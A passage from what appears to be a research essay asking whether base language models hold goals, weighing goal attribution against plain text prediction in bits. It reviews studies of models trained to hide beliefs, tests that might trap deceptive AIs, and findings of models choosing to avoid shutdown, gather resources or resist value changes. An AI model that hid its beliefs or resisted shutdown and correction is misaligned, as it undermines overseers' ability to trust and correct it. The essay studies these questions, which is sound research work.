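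A recent test of lie detectors supports their caution. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and confirmed those beliefs by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Probes that had worked on models merely told to lie did much worse on these models. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to confirm the beliefs. A base model's written reasoning would be weaker evidence of its beliefs, because it might express only what the implied author thinks.

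## Tests that compare the stances on the same completions

Smolin and Wilder tested attributed beliefs by checking how well those beliefs predicted a model's answers. We can test attributed goals the same way, and also score design-stance predictions of the same completions.

### Counting the bits

Each forecaster starts from a description of the model, such as "it continues documents" or "it wants to avoid shutdown", and gives probabilities for the possible completions before anyone samples them. If a forecaster gave a completion a probability of *p*, an ideal code built on the forecast needs log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits to record it. That is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. The total for a description is

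$$\text{total bits}=L+\sum_i \log_2\frac{1}{P(\text{completion}_i\mid\text{prompt}_i,\ \text{description})}$$

where *L* is the number of bits it takes to write the description down. The description with the lowest total predicts best. Without *L*, someone could win by putting a list of all the completions into the description. (Unlike log loss, this total measures how well people predict the model.)

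Of 100 completions of the letter to Mr. Hollis, 90 were refusals and 10 were invitations. Suppose two forecasters predict only which of the two each completion will be. The first expects the model to continue such letters as employers do, gives a refusal a probability of 0.9, and needs about 47 bits to encode the 100 outcomes. The second thinks the model wants to let Mr. Hollis down gently, and gives a refusal a probability of 0.99 to allow for an occasional lapse. Each refusal then takes almost no bits, but each invitation takes 6.6, so the total is about 68. Guessing at even odds would take 100 bits, so attributing the desire predicts the outcomes better than guessing does, but worse than expecting the model to write as employers do.

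The second forecaster can also reach 47 bits by amending the desire so that it "leans nine to one", but each such amendment adds about seven bits to the description. The first forecaster gets the figure of 0.9 from knowing how employers write. We can leave the bits needed to describe that knowledge out of the comparison as long as both forecasters are free to use it.

We can convert a lead in bits to odds by giving a description of *L* bits a prior probability of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>. Each bit of the lead then doubles the odds in favor of the leading description, so a lead of 21 bits gives odds of about two million to one.

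### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used this link between bits and odds to calculate the probability that a system is an agent. They call a description of a system a "device" if it specifies how the system responds to its inputs, and an "agent" if it specifies an outcome that the system pursues. If *x* is the series of inputs and *y* the series of outputs, and the two kinds of description start out equally likely, then

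$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

*M<sub>d</sub>* is the average probability of the outputs under the possible devices, weighted by each device's prior probability. *M<sub>g</sub>* is the same kind of average over possible goals. The probability under each goal is that of an agent that usually takes a best available action but makes mistakes at an unknown rate, averaged over the possible rates. In the most general version, a description of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so longer descriptions start with less weight.

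Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it, which makes 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each. A full table of reactions would take 48 bits to write down, whereas naming one of four balloons takes two. (Their calculation charges a device only for the situations it actually meets.) These are some of their results, converted to bits:

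| What the triangle did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away | 121 | 104 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

A rule for turning at walls predicts the path of the triangle that followed the walls much better than any of the four goals does, so there is little reason to say that the triangle wanted to avoid them. The triangle that wandered to its balloon still counts as an agent, because a device that reacted only to what was in front of it would probably not have reached the balloon. For the random path, neither kind of description is shorter than the 200 bits needed to list 100 random choices among four moves.

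In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to another. Describing this path took 93 bits if the triangle was treated as a device, 133 if it was treated as an agent with a single goal, and only 44 if it was treated as an agent that could change its goal. In Orseau and colleagues' method, each change of goal adds bits, so the total stays low only if changes are rare. A defender of goals in base models who let the model change its goal with every prompt would therefore need extra bits to name each new goal. The defender could avoid this by working out the goal from the prompt, but that would mean working out what the character or the author wants, which a design-stance forecaster does anyway.

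The result depends on which devices and goals the observer considers and how the observer weights them. If a device can be any computer program, it can be one that plans how to reach a goal, so any agent can be described as a device by adding a planner of fixed length. If the observer also penalizes devices for computing time, nearly everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for describing a goal, which is reasonable but fairly arbitrary.

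For base models, the biggest problem with *Agents and Devices* is that it deliberately leaves out the design stance. Its example is a network from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A base model's parameters also make a very long list, so by the same reasoning it would easily qualify as an agent that wants to predict text. But the agent description loses this advantage if the list of devices includes "it continues documents the way they usually go", which is about as short as "it wants to predict text" and gives the same forecasts.

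### Measuring a goal against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead scores each goal separately, by how much attributing that goal improves on random guessing.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or the right end. The mouse can see where the cheese is and goes toward it 80% of the time. To score the goal of getting the cheese, we need to know how a mouse with that goal would behave, and it need not be a perfect mouse. MacDermott and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy: among all the ways of behaving that achieve the goal equally well, assume the most random one, so that the forecast contains nothing except the goal and a level of competence. For a single decision, this gives action *d* in situation *s* the probability

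$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}}$$

*U* is the value of the outcome, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. *β* is the level of competence. At zero the mouse moves at random, and as *β* grows it chooses the better action more and more reliably. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, uses whichever *β* predicts the real behavior best. With *n* possible actions, it is

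$$\text{MEG}_U=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log_2\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

For the mouse, the best *β* is ln 2 (about 0.69), which gives a probability of 0.8 for moving toward the cheese. The score is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 with the natural logarithms that MacDermott and colleagues use. A mouse that always got the cheese would score one bit, and one that ignored it would score zero. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score one bit, because *β* can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

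The score is lower for goals that are easy to reach by accident. In another of their tests, an agent walks across a grid to a target beside a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell, because more ways of walking would have reached it anyway. They also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. A base model would therefore score zero in pretraining for any goal about what happens in the text, and could score above zero only in sampling.

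Again, the observer has to choose which outcomes to measure, and the score depends heavily on that choice. MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it outputs, because for any deterministic system one can make up a reward that it maximizes. They avoid the problem by scoring only the outcomes of the system's actions, not the actions themselves. With a base model, one might score whether the landlord in a series of letters gets his rent, and ignore how the letters are worded. But if the model cared about something nobody thought to measure, such as whether anyone in the letters owned a cat, the score would not reflect it.

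Scores also depend on which situations are tested, so a score from a thousand letters about rent may not hold for recipes. Two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if a different first move leads them into different parts of their environment.

Chance is also far too weak a comparison for a base model. If the landlord gets his rent in 80% of a model's completions, the model scores 0.28 bits for wanting landlords to be paid, the same as the mouse. But landlords may also get their rent in 80% of real letters of this kind, in which case the design stance would predict the same 80% without attributing a goal to the model.

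We can adapt the score by replacing chance with the design-stance forecast. Let *q* be the probability of an outcome in real documents that begin like the prompt, and let the goal tilt that forecast toward the outcomes it favors:

$$P_\beta(\text{outcome}\mid\text{prompt})\ \propto\ q(\text{outcome}\mid\text{prompt})\;e^{\beta U(\text{outcome})}$$

The new score is the number of bits per completion that the tilted forecast saves over *q*. If landlords get their rent in 80% of both real letters and completions, the best forecast has no tilt and the score is zero. If they get it in 60% of real letters but 80% of completions, the tilt saves 0.13 bits per completion, or about 130 bits over a thousand completions. That is easily enough to offset the bits needed to add "and it favors landlords" to the description of the model.

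### What a goal of the model's own would do

A tilt of this kind departs from good text prediction, but the model might just have learned something slightly wrong about letters. If the model has a goal, the same tilt should also appear in unrelated documents.

If the model wants landlords to be paid, that outcome should also be hard to prevent. An experimenter could interrupt the letters with a sentence in which the tenant finds a receipt for the rent. A landlord in a real letter would usually give up at this point, but a model with this goal should still get the landlord paid, perhaps by writing that the receipt is for the wrong month. The experimenter could then block that route too and see how the model continues.

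But a stubborn landlord would also keep looking for another way, and his stubbornness would be a fact about him. The most useful cases are those where the landlord gets help from things he doesn't control. A clerk might lose the receipt, or parliament might change the law on the day he needs it to. An author who liked landlords could also arrange such events, and lucky rescues are more common in novels than in life. So we have to compare the model's novels with real novels, and check that the same outcome keeps occurring when the prompts suggest authors with nothing in common.

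Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for some of these signs in a post-trained model that writes code. They gave it tasks with several steps and found 122 attention heads (parts of a network that bring in information from earlier tokens) that encoded the next step before the model began to write it. When they copied this encoding into a run in another programming language, the model carried out the same step up to 96% of the time using different code, so it could reach the same end by different means.

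However, models of this size did not reliably persist when something unexpected got in their way. The model also seemed to stay on task by repeatedly rereading the instructions in the prompt. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what the heads picked up from the instructions halfway through a step, the model switched to a different step. If the model has to keep rereading a goal from the prompt, the goal belongs to that run of text, and we would expect it to disappear when the prompt is removed.

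Another test changes what the text implies about the speaker. The essay *agents vs predictors concrete differentiating factors* suggests filling a prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. An agent that wanted to behave well should ignore them, whereas a predictor should follow them, as it would examples of wrong answers.

The essay's other main test uses many samples. For example, a trap might get one in a hundred deceptive AIs to reveal their deception. A model that is itself one of the other 99 will avoid the trap however often we try. But if the model is only predicting what a deceptive AI would do, its completions should cover the whole range of such AIs, and about one in a hundred should fall for the trap. We would then have a better than 99% chance of seeing this at least once in 500 samples. The test suits base models well because we can sample them as often as we like from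 exactly the same prompt.

A model could fail all of these tests and still have a goal it is bad at pursuing. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give this as one reason for studying a model's internal activity along with its behavior. They had a post-trained model find its way through mazes drawn in text. When they left a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of its runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Either a desire for keys or prediction could explain this, since a predictor would have learned that in most games and stories a key is there for someone to pick up.

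### The coin-flip experiment

Marks, Lindsey and Olah ran an experiment that comes close to the test we need, because it measures bias in the model's prediction of an event that no character controls. They wrote a message from a user who offers an AI two tasks and says a coin flip will decide between them. In their printed example, heads means calculating the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to find the best way to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off after the user flips the coin, at the words "it came up", and the model supplies the next word.

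Claude Sonnet 4.5, the post-trained model, continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. An earlier analysis by Anthropic had found that the dice problem was among this model's most preferred tasks and the poisoning program among its least preferred. The model was writing the user's words, which post-training had hardly prepared it to do, and the result of a coin flip doesn't depend on what anybody in the conversation wants.

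To check that this was not an accident, Marks and colleagues paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones. They used every pair twice, once with the preferred task on heads and once with it on tails, which made 50 prompts. Swapping the sides matters because a model might assign a higher probability to the word "heads" regardless of the task. A model that always gave heads a 60% probability would give the preferred task 60% in half of the prompts and 40% in the other half, or 50% on average.

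For each prompt, they ignored all continuations except "heads" and "tails" and calculated the share that went to the preferred task. Across all the prompts, the post-trained model gave the preferred task a much higher share. The base model it came from typically gave each outcome about 50%.

We can work out what the preference is worth in bits from the printed example. Of the 89% that went to either side of the coin, the preferred task got 88, so a forecaster who attributes the preference gives it a probability of 88/89, or about 98.9%. On the post-trained model, the average cost per flip is

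$$\tfrac{88}{89}\log_2\tfrac{89}{88}+\tfrac{1}{89}\log_2 89\approx 0.09\text{ bits}$$

and on a model at even odds it is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{89}{88}+\tfrac12\log_2 89\approx 3.2\text{ bits}$$

A forecaster who assumes no preference pays exactly one bit per flip in both cases.

| Forecast for the preferred task | Cost per flip, post-trained model | Cost per flip, model at even odds |
|---|---|---|
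| 98.9% | 0.09 bits | 3.2 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

We also have to count the bits needed to describe the preference. There are 252 ways to divide ten tasks into five preferred and five dispreferred ones, so specifying the division takes about eight bits, and stating the strength of the preference as a percentage takes about seven more. If all 50 flips were like the printed one, attributing the preference to the post-trained model would save about 46 bits, compared with the 15 needed to describe it. The tilt may well be weaker on some of the other prompts. Attributing the preference to the base model would take about 112 bits more than assuming no preference, even before adding the bits for the description.

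The saving shows that the preference helps us predict the post-trained model, but not whose preference it is. Marks and colleagues consider that the network might have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or that the Assistant's traits might leak into everything the network writes. The network might also have learned to predict that events generally turn out as the Assistant would like. Alternatively, post-training may have taught the model to steer away from any text that is about to become dangerous, since it refuses to continue a document with instructions for making anthrax even outside a conversation. To separate this from a preference between tasks, one could repeat the flips with disliked tasks that are boring but not dangerous.

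The design stance predicted the base model's result, because in real documents a coin comes up heads about as often as tails, no matter what depends on the toss. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this base model lacked these preferences.

But the preferences were the Assistant's, and a base model could have others. It might favor outcomes that lead to repetitive text, or to text about the sea, and the 50 prompts might not reveal this. To look for unknown preferences, an experimenter could pair a large number of varied outcomes, use half of the flips to estimate how much the model favors each one, and forecast the other half from those estimates. If encoding the other half with these forecasts takes less than one bit per flip, including the bits needed to encode the list of estimates, the model has some preference.

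Finding a weak preference would take many flips. If a model gave its preferred outcomes a 55% probability, knowing about them would save only 0.007 bits per flip, and it would take about 1,100 flips to offset the eight bits for a list of ten tasks. Fifty prompts can rule out a strong preference but not one this weak.

### Asking base models what they want

Most of the evidence that people offer for goals in base models is much more direct, and consists of the models' stated preferences. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write many test questions, including some about whether a model would accept being shut down. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), they found that larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and that models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback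 expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown.

The finding about shutdown concerns the effect of post-training, so it is weak evidence that base models mind being shut down. The finding about size could apply to base models, but larger models are also better at predicting what an AI in a conversation would say, and AIs in fiction often cling to their goals. Changing the speaker is one way to tell these explanations apart. A base model that has a robot plead to stay switched on might, in the same scene, have a tired lighthouse keeper look forward to the day they turn off the lamp. If the wish to keep running appears only when the robot is speaking, it belongs to the character rather than the model.

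A first-person sentence is even harder to interpret in a base model than in an assistant. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), which studies why models agree with users, repeated some of its experiments on a base model, which required changing the prompts' wording. The original prompts used the phrase "I believe the answer is", which relies on "I" meaning the user and "you" meaning the model, a convention that post-training establishes. Without that convention, the "I" in "I don't want to be shut down" refers to whoever is speaking in the document.

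Multiple-choice questions have a different problem, because a base model may choose an option by its position. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested three base models on questions about values, and all three chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time. The paper is right not to treat these answers as preferences, because the rule "it picks option 1" takes only a few bits to state and predicts nearly every answer.

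Turning the question into the start of a sentence works better. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) uses openings such as "My favorite animal is the" and measures the probability that the model gives to each animal. It averages the results over 50 differently worded openings so that they don't depend on a single phrasing. This avoids the problem with lists, but "my" still refers to an unknown narrator. If owls get the highest probability, that may only reflect that people who write such sentences like owls.

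*Are base models aligned by default?*, a small online experiment, shows how much the narrator matters. It gave five Qwen3 base models 28 requests made to an AI, such as a request for a fake email from a bank, each followed by the words "I would choose to". It then compared the probability of verbs like "refuse" with that of verbs like "help". In the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, verbs like "refuse" got 76% of the two groups' combined probability, compared with 4% in the smallest.

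When the sentence began "As an immoral person", the largest model switched to helping with nearly all of the requests, and its refusal rate was 81 percentage points lower than with "As a moral person". We therefore learn more about the completion from one word about the speaker than from any goal we might attribute to larger base models, such as wanting to behave well. The result without either phrase has a similar explanation, since a narrator whom users ask for favors sounds like an AI assistant, and assistants in recent text often refuse such requests. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with how real documents with these openings continue, so we can't tell whether the model departed from good prediction.

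*Alignment Pretraining* provides much better evidence, because it changed the training text and measured the effect on base models. Each of its 4,174 questions describes a situation and offers an AI two actions. One action, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources, is misaligned but would be useful for many different goals. The researchers presented the answers in both orders and had included multiple-choice questions in the training text, so the format was not new to the models.

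A base model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, which could look like an early form of the desire to survive that many people expect of a capable agent. When the researchers filtered out most of the text about AI, the figure fell to 31%. When they instead added stories and articles about AIs behaving well, about 1% of the training text, it fell to 9%. Adding similar material about AIs behaving badly raised it to 51%.

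We would expect these changes if the models were predicting how an AI character behaves, based on what they had read about AIs. If being good at prediction had given the models a desire to survive, that desire should have been about as strong in all four, since they were the same size and had nearly the same amount of training. *Alignment Pretraining* describes the questions as measuring how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" will act. On other questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the good examples still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, but the bad examples had no effect. So the models learned something fairly general from the good examples, though it may have been only a general expectation about AIs.

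Evidence of self-preservation is hard to interpret even in post-trained models that act on their own. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, found two studies that had tested for it, both with positive results. In one, the model could achieve its goal only through a harmful action, so it may just have been solving the problem. In the other, models resisted changes to their values much less when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat. The review concludes that a simpler pattern of behavior, triggered by the design of the scenarios, could explain the results.

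The coin flip would be a better test of whether a base model wants to avoid shutdown. In the maintenance log about retiring the model's server, two engineers could disagree and flip a coin to decide. Neither engineer can influence the coin, and the experimenter can swap which side saves the server and write the same scene as a play, a news report or a letter home. In a control version, the engineers would flip for the office photocopier, in case writers generally let old machines survive. If the model's completions had the coin save its own server more often than the photocopier in every kind of document, it would be hard to attribute the result to any character.
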